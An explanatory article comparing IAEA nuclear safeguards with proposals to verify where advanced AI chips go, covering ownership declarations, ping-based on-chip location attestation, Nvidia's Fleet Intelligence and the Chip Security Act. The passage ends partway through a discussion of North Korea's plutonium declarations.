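# IAEA nuclear safeguards as a model for pairing declarations with independent verification of AI chips

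## What nuclear safeguards do and why chip tracking is compared with them

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. A state declares what material it holds and where, and IAEA inspectors test that declaration with measurements, seals, cameras and information from outside the state. By June 2025 the agency had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Researchers and officials who want to know where advanced AI chips go after their first sale have taken an interest in safeguards because they face a similar problem.

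In both nuclear safeguards and AI chip tracking, one party holds something with ordinary and dangerous uses, and declares how much it has and where. Another party needs to know whether the declaration is true, and taking the holder's word would leave the holder free to cheat. Watching everything constantly would be prohibitively expensive, and few holders would agree to it because a permanent outside observer would learn the secrets of reactor operators and data-centre owners. Safeguards are a compromise in which the holder does most of the bookkeeping and a verifier uses evidence the holder does not control to check enough of the declaration to make cheating risky.

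### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. They wanted it to spread civil nuclear technology while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In December 2025, CNN reported that it had 181 member states and about 2,500 employees. The agency reports its inspectors' findings to a Board of Governors, which is drawn from 35 member states and meets five times a year.

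The first safeguards covered only specific items. According to an IAEA brochure on the system's history, Canada concluded the first agreement in 1959, and inspectors made their first field visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. Through the 1960s, countries that had received reactors or fuel from a supplier asked the agency to safeguard those goods. The recipient promised not to use the items listed in the agreement for any military purpose, and the agreement covered nothing else. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind.

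The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, to place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and to let the agency verify its compliance. The five nuclear-weapon states are not required to accept safeguards, but each has made a voluntary offer that lists some civil facilities, and the IAEA applies safeguards at a selection of them.

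A state without nuclear weapons carries out its side of the treaty by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. "Nuclear material" means uranium, plutonium and thorium. Radioactive sources made of other elements, such as the cobalt in some hospital equipment, do not count. Because the definition includes natural and depleted uranium, which cannot be used directly to make a bomb, almost every country has something to declare, even if it has no reactor.

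A comprehensive safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to verify that a state has not diverted declared nuclear material to a forbidden use. It does not stop the state from enriching uranium or separating plutonium. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, safeguards aim to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity" (roughly the amount needed for one nuclear explosive) and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Inspectors have no power to seize material or prevent anyone from moving it, so any restraint comes from the likelihood of being caught and from what other governments might do next.

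Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for material a state never declared.

### Operator, state and agency

Three parties share the work. The plant operator measures the nuclear material by weighing containers, taking samples and counting fuel rods, and records the results. A state authority, usually the national nuclear regulator or an office within it, collects the operators' figures and reports them to the IAEA. The European Commission and a joint agency of Brazil and Argentina also run regional systems. The IAEA then checks the reports against the operators' records, and both against the material.

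The IAEA compares this check to a bank audit. An inspector checks a facility's records against the state's reports, then confirms that the material is physically there. The physical check provides most of the assurance, because a cheater can easily make two sets of papers agree but must also leave something in the storeroom that has the right weight and gives off the right radiation.

Most of the information the IAEA uses still comes from the state under inspection, and very little comes from third parties such as other governments. The effectiveness of safeguards therefore depends "to a large extent", as the IAEA says, on how well states run their own accounting systems and how far they cooperate. The agency puts considerable effort into improving these systems, and in the year to June 2025 it trained more than 358 experts from 147 states. Careless accounting, even by an honest state, produces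 discrepancies that inspectors must spend time investigating, and it makes it easier for people inside the country to steal material undetected.

In a hypothetical but typical case, a steel cylinder of low-enriched uranium arrives at a fuel factory in January. The operator weighs it and records its number, weight and enrichment (the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235) in the plant's books, and the state authority reports the receipt to the IAEA. In March an inspector visits, confirms that the books match the report, finds the cylinder, weighs it again and holds a radiation detector against the steel to estimate the enrichment without opening it. The inspector may also send a small sample to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, for more exact analysis. The factory does not need the cylinder until winter, so the inspector seals it. In September another inspector finds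 the seal intact and does not need to repeat the March measurements. After the year ends, analysts in Vienna consider these results along with all the other information they have on the country, and the agency reports its conclusion to the Board of Governors.

That conclusion applies to the country, not to any individual cylinder. If a country has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA will conclude at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It will drop the word "declared" only if the country also has an additional protocol and the IAEA has finished looking for signs of hidden material and found none.

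### The size of the system

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals. It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. These are the most recent activity figures, and they come from a video that the agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*.

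The IAEA's safeguards operation is small. For 2023 the agency reports a safeguards staff of 848, including just over 275 core inspectors, and a regular budget of €162 million plus €28 million in extra contributions. That money covered 1,367 facilities and other locations, or about €139,000 each. The material under safeguards amounted to 235,939 significant quantities, each roughly a bomb's worth, so the system cost around €800 a year per significant quantity. This average is crude because inspectors go most often to places with separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and much less often to material that a state would need years to turn into a weapon. Equipment is also a large cost. By mid-2025 the safeguards department had some 55,600 registered items, bought for more than €259 million.

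Between 2010 and the brochure's 2024 edition, the quantity of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 37 per cent, while the number of facilities and other locations rose by 17 per cent.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and reached conclusions for 175 of them, according to its annual statement. Those conclusions differ considerably in how much assurance they give.

| Basis for safeguards in 2024 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
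|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still under way | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement, no additional protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
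| Item-specific agreement | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| Comprehensive agreement with an old-style exemption for small holdings | 15 | None |

The strongest conclusion went to 75 states, fewer than half. The 15 at the bottom have little or no nuclear material, and in the 1970s the IAEA designed a simplified protocol to spare such countries paperwork. The original text suspends both the state's duty to submit a first report of its holdings and the agency's right to verify anything there. The Board of Governors decided in 2005 that this was a weakness, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about a state that keeps the old text. Nobody suspects most of these countries of anything, but the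 IAEA has no declaration to check and no right to check one, so it has no grounds for saying that all is well.

### AI chips and the limits of paper records

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training and running a neural network. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and a single high-end chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Data-centre builders buy them by the thousand, already mounted in servers, and the largest sites contain hundreds of thousands.

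In October 2022 the US government began to restrict exports of the most capable chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers and enforces export controls within the US Department of Commerce, requires a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds to certain destinations. It has since revised the thresholds, destinations and licensing policy several times, sometimes tightening the controls and sometimes loosening them. BIS says it is concerned that the chips could help a rival's armed forces build military AI, support mass surveillance, and speed up the simulations used to design weapons, including nuclear weapons. Hospitals, banks and film studios use the same hardware, so an inspector cannot tell what an owner intends by examining the chip alone, just as with uranium.

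Uranium enrichment and advanced chip manufacturing are also both so difficult that only a few suppliers can do them at scale. A bomb takes kilograms of fissile material, and training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, so a verifier could miss a small amount of either without missing enough to build a bomb or train such a model.

AI chips currently differ sharply from safeguarded uranium in what happens to information about them after a sale. An export licence application names a buyer, an end user and a destination. This information comes from parties with an interest in the sale, and it describes only where the chip is meant to go at the time of the application. Server makers, distributors and resellers in several countries may then handle the chip before anyone switches it on. US law still applies to these later transfers, and an owner who ships a controlled chip to a forbidden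 destination without a licence breaks it. But no general rule requires the second or third owner to tell BIS that a server has changed hands, and the invoices stay with the firms that wrote them. BIS can send an officer to check whether a server is at its documented location, but it has few officers abroad, and a shell company can disappear before the visit. Smugglers have used chains of intermediaries like these to get restricted chips into China.

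A comprehensive safeguards agreement deals with the equivalent problem for uranium by requiring the state to account for the material for as long as it remains under safeguards, whoever owns it. An obvious proposal is to do the same for chips. Each chip would have an ownership record stating who holds it and where, and the holder would file a transfer report when selling, moving or scrapping it.

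Such a scheme would start with a weaker legal basis than the IAEA has today, because no treaty obliges any state to declare all its AI chips. A condition that a supplier country attaches to particular goods is much closer to the item-by-item agreements of the 1960s, and like them it would not cover anything off the list. The division of labour would also differ. A chip's owner corresponds fairly well to the operator of a nuclear plant, but if the United States ran the scheme alone, there might be no state authority between the owner and the inspector to collect and vouch for the figures. BIS would then receive declarations directly from companies, many of them foreign, and test them. It would also write the rules and grant the licences, whereas the IAEA does not decide who may buy a reactor.

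A register of owners would also be only a better set of records. Safeguards get their value from inspectors who check records against the material on site, and chips would need an equivalent check. The leading candidate is on-chip attestation, a cryptographically signed message from a chip that proves its identity and sometimes the state of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. If it works, a verifier could test part of a declaration without sending anyone to the building. Uranium inspectors, however, have always combined methods, including counting, weighing, sampling, seals and satellite images, because each method misses things that another can catch. The question is therefore whether ownership records can serve as the declaration for AI chips, with on-chip attestation as one of the tests, and what other tests a verifier would need to draw conclusions as strong as the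 IAEA's about declared uranium.

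## What chip ownership records state and what on-chip attestation measures

Suppose a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, buys a server containing eight AI chips. An ownership record for one of those chips might give its serial number, the company's name, the data centre's address and the use the company promised to make of it. These are all claims by interested parties. On-chip attestation provides narrower evidence that a device holding a particular secret key signed a particular number at a particular time. If the verifier timed the exchange, it also shows the device's maximum possible distance from the verifier.

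A regulator cares about nearly everything in the record. The signed message would be of little use by itself, but it is useful alongside the record because the company cannot fake it.

### Records that already exist

When a controlled chip leaves the United States, the exporter files an electronic declaration with the government. The filing names the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the country of destination, the quantity, the value and any licence number. It does not list each chip's serial number. It also covers only exports from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and contract manufacturers there and elsewhere build many of the servers, so a server can travel from its assembler to Johor without a US export filing.

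If the chip needs a licence, BIS gets more detail. Besides the buyer, the end user and the destination, the applicant names any intermediaries and describes the intended use. The file often includes a statement in which the buyer confirms that use and promises not to pass the chips on without permission. BIS can attach conditions to the licence, such as a limit on resale or a duty to report delivery. More sales now need a licence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS issued rules that require one to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal, and it wants to stop Chinese firms from using restricted chips remotely through data centres there.

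A licence file includes some facts unrelated to location. According to Quartz (2026), BIS confirmed in guidance that firms headquartered in China and their subsidiaries have needed a licence for these chips anywhere outside the United States since November 2023. If the Johor company's parent is in Shanghai, the server can be in the building named on the form and still be there unlawfully.

Sellers' records come closest to tracking individual chips. Each data-centre processor and server has a serial number, and the seller records which customer received it, mainly to handle warranty claims. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, so its records may name the server maker rather than the data centre. A record also becomes outdated when the chip is first resold, unless the new owner asks for a repair. Exporters must keep their paperwork for five years, and an investigator who suspects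 a particular sale can reconstruct it by going from firm to firm, but nobody can do that for every chip.

These records do not form a register that could show which chips have gone missing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, therefore had to build a simulation from press reports and online listings to estimate how many AI chips smugglers took into China in 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Its sources described smugglers who labelled their shipments as tea or toys.

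### Proposed notifications and registries

CNAS recommended that BIS require notification when controlled AI chips are exported, re-exported (shipped from one foreign country to another) or transferred to a new owner. The think tank believes BIS could do this under its existing authorities, without waiting for Congress. If the Johor company sold its server to another Malaysian firm, BIS would learn of the sale even if the server stayed in Malaysia.

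Notifications record changes in ownership, so chips sold before the rule took effect would go unrecorded until somebody sold them again. A chip registry would fill that gap with a standing list of every covered chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, suggests that each entry might include a unique identifier such as a serial number, the purchasing company, and the country or site where the chip operates. The paper credits the registry idea to two researchers writing in 2023, Yonadav Shavit and Mauricio Baker. Baker proposed it in a study of lessons from nuclear arms control for AI treaties.

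Such a registry entry would be a declaration in the safeguards sense because it would be specific enough for someone to disprove. A smuggler could still file a false entry, so CNAS paired its notification rule with a technical test. As a condition of importing chips, BIS could require owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China.

### From a secret key to a signed reply

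Attestation relies on public-key cryptography. A device holds a private key, a long secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that private key, but cannot use the public key to forge one.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer places a private key inside the chip, designed never to leave it, and issues a certificate that links the matching public key to a genuine chip of that model.
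2. Later, the verifier's server picks a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and notes the time.
3. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware, combines it with the random number and signs the result with its private key.
4. The server notes when the signed reply arrives.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the firmware fingerprint with the manufacturer's list of approved versions.

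The random number stops the owner from reusing an old reply. A chip cannot sign a number it has not received, so a valid signature proves that the chip was powered on and connected after the server sent the number.

Every mobile phone has a unique identification number, which the network checks against a blocklist of stolen phones before letting the phone connect, as IAPS describes. A thief can copy that number, just as someone can copy a chip's serial number from a sticker or a file. A chip's signature is much harder to fake, provided that nobody has extracted the private key from the chip.

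According to Nvidia's technical description, the company's attestation service confirms that a chip is authentic and its configuration unaltered by checking the chip's signed evidence against published reference files that describe the correct firmware. These checks do not establish where the chip is.

### How timing bounds distance

IAPS advises against relying on GPS, the simplest way to locate a chip, because equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal and real signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre. Methods that use nearby mobile masts or wifi routers need an antenna and depend on infrastructure that an attacker can imitate. The paper favours ping-based location verification, which uses the two times the server recorded in the procedure above.

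No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Let *d* be the distance between the server and the chip, *c* the speed of light and *T* the time between challenge and reply. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so *T* must be at least 2*d*/*c*. Rearranging gives

*d* ≤ *cT*/2.

If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the signal travelled at most 300 km in total, so the chip is within 150 km of the server.

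If the server is in Singapore and the chip is in Johor, a reply that places the chip within 150 km of the server cannot show whether it is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. This matters if a licence names Malaysia, because the reply cannot confirm that the chip is there. The reply easily rules out Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, which is roughly 2,000 km away. Even a round trip of 10 milliseconds, which places the chip within 1,500 km, would rule it out.

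A chip's reply takes longer than light would need to cover the same distance, which loosens the limit a verifier can put on how far the chip is from its server. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, routers queue data, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Suppose the round trip takes 1 millisecond and the signing takes 4. The server measures 5 milliseconds, so the maximum distance grows from 150 km to 750 km. The verifier could subtract the 4 milliseconds to recover the tighter limit, but only if it is certain that the chip cannot sign faster. An owner who cut the signing time to 2 milliseconds could use the time saved to hide up to 300 km of extra distance.

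Each of these delays increases *T* and so enlarges the circle, which still contains the chip. An owner can add delay to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer than it is, because the reply would have to travel faster than light or be sent before the chip received the random number.

Suppose a smuggler has moved the chip to Shenzhen and left an ordinary computer in Johor to answer in its place. That computer receives the challenge almost at once, but it does not have the private key, so it must forward the challenge to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and wait for the signature. The round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds, so a verifier that accepts only replies within 10 milliseconds will reject the reply.

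A fast reply to a ping proves that the chip is near the server, which can confirm an honest owner's account of where it is. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Johor behind a congested connection. It isn't enough to establish smuggling, but it gives the verifier a reason to ask questions or send someone to look.

The guarantee also weakens if the verifier estimates the chip's actual distance instead of relying on the physical limit. Many location schemes do this, using the speed that data usually achieves on the public internet. If the verifier assumes 100 km per millisecond, it will estimate that a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip is 500 km away. IAPS points out that an owner could avoid the usual congestion and routing by using dark fibre, cable reserved for private traffic. If data then travelled at 200 km per millisecond, the chip could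 be 1,000 km away. The speed-of-light limit of 1,500 km would still hold.

The precision a verifier needs depends on geography. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could not rule out that a chip is in China even if the chip replied in 1 millisecond. The verifier would need a shorter round trip or more servers. With several servers in different places, each reply gives a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision of timing methods at anywhere from about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a round trip of about a fifth of a millisecond at the speed of light. Either figure is precise enough to separate most countries but too coarse to distinguish two data centres in the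 same city.

IAPS judges that chip designers could soon add purely software-based location verification, and that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That estimate covers only showing that chips are outside restricted countries. Locating any chip anywhere in the world would take a much larger network of trusted servers and raises several problems that the paper does not solve.

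### What a valid reply leaves open

A chip's signature is the same whoever owns it. If the Johor company sells its server to a Chinese subsidiary next door, the chip will keep producing valid replies with the same timing. The signature also does not identify the user. A cloud company's customers may log in from anywhere, so a laboratory in Beijing can train a model in Johor while the chip passes every location test. A reply does not show what the chip is computing either, because the same approved firmware will run a weapons simulation or a film studio's rendering job.

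On-chip location attestation would let others check owners' claims about where their chips are, while revealing little about the owners' business. IAPS stresses that it would not permit invasive monitoring by one side. Owners may see these limits as an advantage.

A chip that is off, disconnected or still in its box does not reply to the verifier. Honest owners have many such chips, because they keep spares, send hardware for repair and wait for buildings to get power. A smuggled chip behind a firewall looks the same, so under a voluntary scheme the verifier learns almost nothing from a missing reply. Missing replies become informative only when the owner has a duty to respond, as under the licence condition that CNAS proposed, because the owner must then explain each one.

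Each valid reply also applies only to the moment it was sent. A chip could respond from Johor in January, be moved elsewhere for the spring and respond from Johor again in June. More frequent challenges shorten the time a chip could be away unnoticed. IAPS also suggests watching for changes in a chip's usual response time. If a chip has taken 3 milliseconds to respond for months and suddenly takes 9, someone may have moved it. A new network connection could have the same effect, so this is also only a reason to investigate.

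A verifier can challenge only chips that it knows about. Attestation therefore tests whether a company's declaration is correct, but it cannot show that the declaration lists every chip the company owns.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced a tool with some of these functions in December 2025. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the tool began as a voluntary service to help operators monitor the health of their chips and could indicate which country a chip was in. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. According to TechSpot, software that the operator installs on its own servers sends data on temperature, energy use, faults and location to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform.

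On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out GPUs ("neoclouds"). These customers are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number was rising. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the hardware is still there.

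The 100,000 GPUs covered are fewer than any one of the largest AI data centres holds, and fewer than CNAS's median estimate for the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that the announcement included no start date, no list of chip models and no total for the chips Nvidia has in use. Nvidia also did not explain what will happen to a provider that refuses.

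Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper chips and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it offers attestation only on Blackwell and later, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a page of the tool's manual. On Hopper chips such as the H100, which appears most often in the smuggling cases CNAS collected, the tool can pass on what the operator's server reports, but without a signed message from the chip to back it up.

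EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes Nvidia's tool as combining server data with communication delays to locate chips. If Nvidia times signed replies from the chip, the operator cannot make the chip appear closer than it is. If the tool relies on data from the operator's machine, such as an internet address, a dishonest operator could alter the data before sending it. Nvidia's announcement did not specify which kind of evidence a BIS auditor would see. Either way, the evidence would pass through Nvidia, whose role as verifier is awkward because it sold the chips.

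CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. In the other, shell companies buy smaller numbers from resellers. The choice of neoclouds fits the first route, but a shell company that never claims to be a cloud provider would fall outside the requirement.

Honest buyers may readily adopt the tool if it speeds up their licences. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would promise to implement it if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new licensing rules were adding compliance work for Malaysian customers who had already passed screening.

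### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make this sort of checking a legal requirement. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

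The committee's text defines such a mechanism broadly. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and ping-based location verification would qualify, as would periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and one would be enough. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced and that an owner with notice could rearrange the evidence.

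The definition is also broad enough to include company attestations, which MIT Technology Review lists with inspections and location signals as ways to comply, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A company attestation is a statement by a firm, whereas on-chip attestation relies on a signed message from the chip. If Commerce accepted company attestations alone, the act would add another declaration without an independent way to test it.

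The semiconductor industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, and Foster has an interest in showing that his bill can work.

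Nvidia's later conduct partly supports him, since it now requires its foreign cloud customers to use a location tool and cannot easily maintain that such tools are infeasible. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because nobody has yet shown publicly how Fleet Intelligence performs against an operator who is trying to deceive it. Both IAPS and CSET expect that well-resourced adversaries could defeat location checks.

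In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures on chip exports, including the Chip Security Act, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures, which was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December Congress had not passed the package, and congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence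 bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law, though negotiators can still change its wording.

Scott gave his approval shortly before a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls.

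### Which claims attestation can test

The table lists the claims that an ownership record might contain about the server in Johor. It applies to the best case, in which the chip supports attestation, its private key is still secret, and a trusted server in Singapore times the signed replies.

| Claim in the record | Can attestation test it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is a genuine one of the stated model, with the stated identity | Yes | The signature must match the manufacturer's certificate |
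| The chip runs approved firmware | Yes | The signed reply includes a fingerprint of the firmware |
| The chip is outside China | Yes, if the reply is fast | A slow reply leaves the question open |
| The chip is in Malaysia | Rarely | Singapore and Indonesia lie within the same circle |
| The chip is in the named building | No | The bound is tens of kilometres wide at best |
| The chip has stayed put since the last check | Only in part | Replies cover single moments, though a change in timing may suggest a move |
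| The named company owns the chip | No | A sale changes nothing in the signature |
| The owner has no parent company in China | No | Only corporate records can show this |
| Only permitted customers use the chip, for permitted purposes | No | Remote users and their work do not appear in the reply |
| The owner has scrapped the chip | It can only disprove this | Silence fits the claim, while a later valid reply would refute it |
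| The record lists every chip the company holds | No | The verifier cannot challenge a chip it does not know about |

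## Why safeguards begin with a declaration

A measurement of a chip's location means little until someone has said where the chip should be. A signed reply showing that a chip is within 150 km of Singapore is consistent with its owner's declaration that it is in Johor, but would contradict a declaration that it is in Frankfurt. For the same reason, the IAEA asks a state to report its nuclear material before inspectors start measuring it.

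### What counts as a declaration

A declaration is a statement by the party under inspection of what it holds, where, and what has changed, in enough detail that someone could prove it wrong. Other kinds of paperwork look similar. A licence comes from the authority and permits a future act, so a BIS licence to sell a server to Johor is valid even if the server never arrives. In a self-certification, a company states that it follows the rules and nobody else checks. A registry entry may contain the same serial number and address as a declaration, but the company risks nothing by filing a false one if nobody compares it with the chip.

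The first nuclear safeguards were close to self-certification. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how countries that exported reactors and nuclear material required importers to declare that the goods were only for peaceful use. Some exporters then sent their own inspectors to check, and over time added accounts and laboratory samples. The accounts mattered because a promise of peaceful use is very hard to test on any particular day, but if the importer states that a store holds 40 fuel elements, an inspector can count them.

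### What a state has to report

The IAEA bases its comprehensive safeguards agreements on a standard text, INFCIRC/153, which sets out the main reports. Supplementary arrangements between the agency and each state add detail, including the deadlines for describing facilities. The table follows the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016).

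| Report | Main contents | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material under safeguards, and where it is | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Design information, existing facility | Purpose, capacity, location, layout, flow of material, accounting procedures | 60 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Design information, new facility | An outline, then a full questionnaire, then an "as-built" version | On the decision to build; 180 days before construction; 180 days before nuclear material arrives |
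| Inventory change report | Each batch that entered or left, with the date, origin and destination | 30 days after the end of the month of the change |
| Material balance report | Opening stock, changes, the closing stock the books predict, and the closing stock found | 30 days after the physical inventory |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch found, listed separately | With the material balance report |
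| Special report | A possible loss above an agreed limit, or an unexpected change that would let someone remove material | Without delay |

The initial report covers material pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, but not uranium still in mines and ore mills. Design information lets the IAEA decide where to measure and where to put cameras. Inspectors can also check it against the site, and a pipe they find there that isn't in the drawings needs an explanation.

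The accounts depend on dividing each facility into material balance areas. For each area, the operator must be able to determine the quantity in every transfer across its boundary and take stock of everything inside when necessary. A fuel factory might have one area for the store where uranium cylinders arrive, another for the hall where workers turn the uranium into pellets and rods, and a third for finished fuel. Key measurement points, such as the scale at the door of the cylinder store, are places within or between these areas where the material is in a form that can be measured.

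Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but each extra boundary needs its own measurements. The state can ask for a special area around a commercially secret process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without studying the equipment. A data-centre owner would probably want a similar arrangement, with the server hall as the area and the loading dock as the measurement point.

If a cylinder of low-enriched uranium reaches the factory's store on 10 January, the state must report the receipt by 2 March, identifying the batch, its weight and enrichment, and the area it came from. When workers move the cylinder into the process hall, the state reports a shipment from one area and a receipt in the other, although the uranium never left the building. About once a year, the operator stops and counts everything. The material balance report compares that count with the books, and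 any difference is called "material unaccounted for". The IAEA keeps parallel books and sends the state the figures from them twice a year.

A state must also normally tell the IAEA about an export at least two weeks before preparing it for shipment if it contains more than one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights material by its usefulness in a weapon. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A cylinder with 1,500 kg of uranium at 4 per cent therefore counts as 1,500 × 0.04², or 2.4 effective kilograms. The notice gives inspectors time to measure and seal the cylinder before it leaves, though they are not allowed to delay the shipment.

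Reactors complicate nuclear material accounting because they create plutonium and consume uranium. Nobody can weigh the new plutonium while it is inside the fuel, so the operator calculates the amount from how long the fuel has been in the reactor and at what power. The state therefore has to get that operating history right too.

### North Korea's initial report

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but took more than six years. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May, well before it was due.

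The report was surprisingly informative. Until then the IAEA had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997) by Fischer, a historian of the agency (the DPRK is North Korea). The report added a 5-megawatt reactor that North Korea had built itself, a fuel factory, two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was in fact a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. That same month an official publicly confirmed that the country had made plutonium and described the work as peaceful research, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium*.

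North Korea told inspectors that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium at the laboratory, far too little for a bomb. It said workers had extracted the plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods from the 5-megawatt reactor. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handled the purified plutonium. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna and others in Europe and the United States analysed the samples and wipes.

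Albright, in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), explains how the wipes contradicted the story of a single campaign. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing strips out the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. Ignoring americium's own much slower decay, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 after *t* years is

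*R* = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1.

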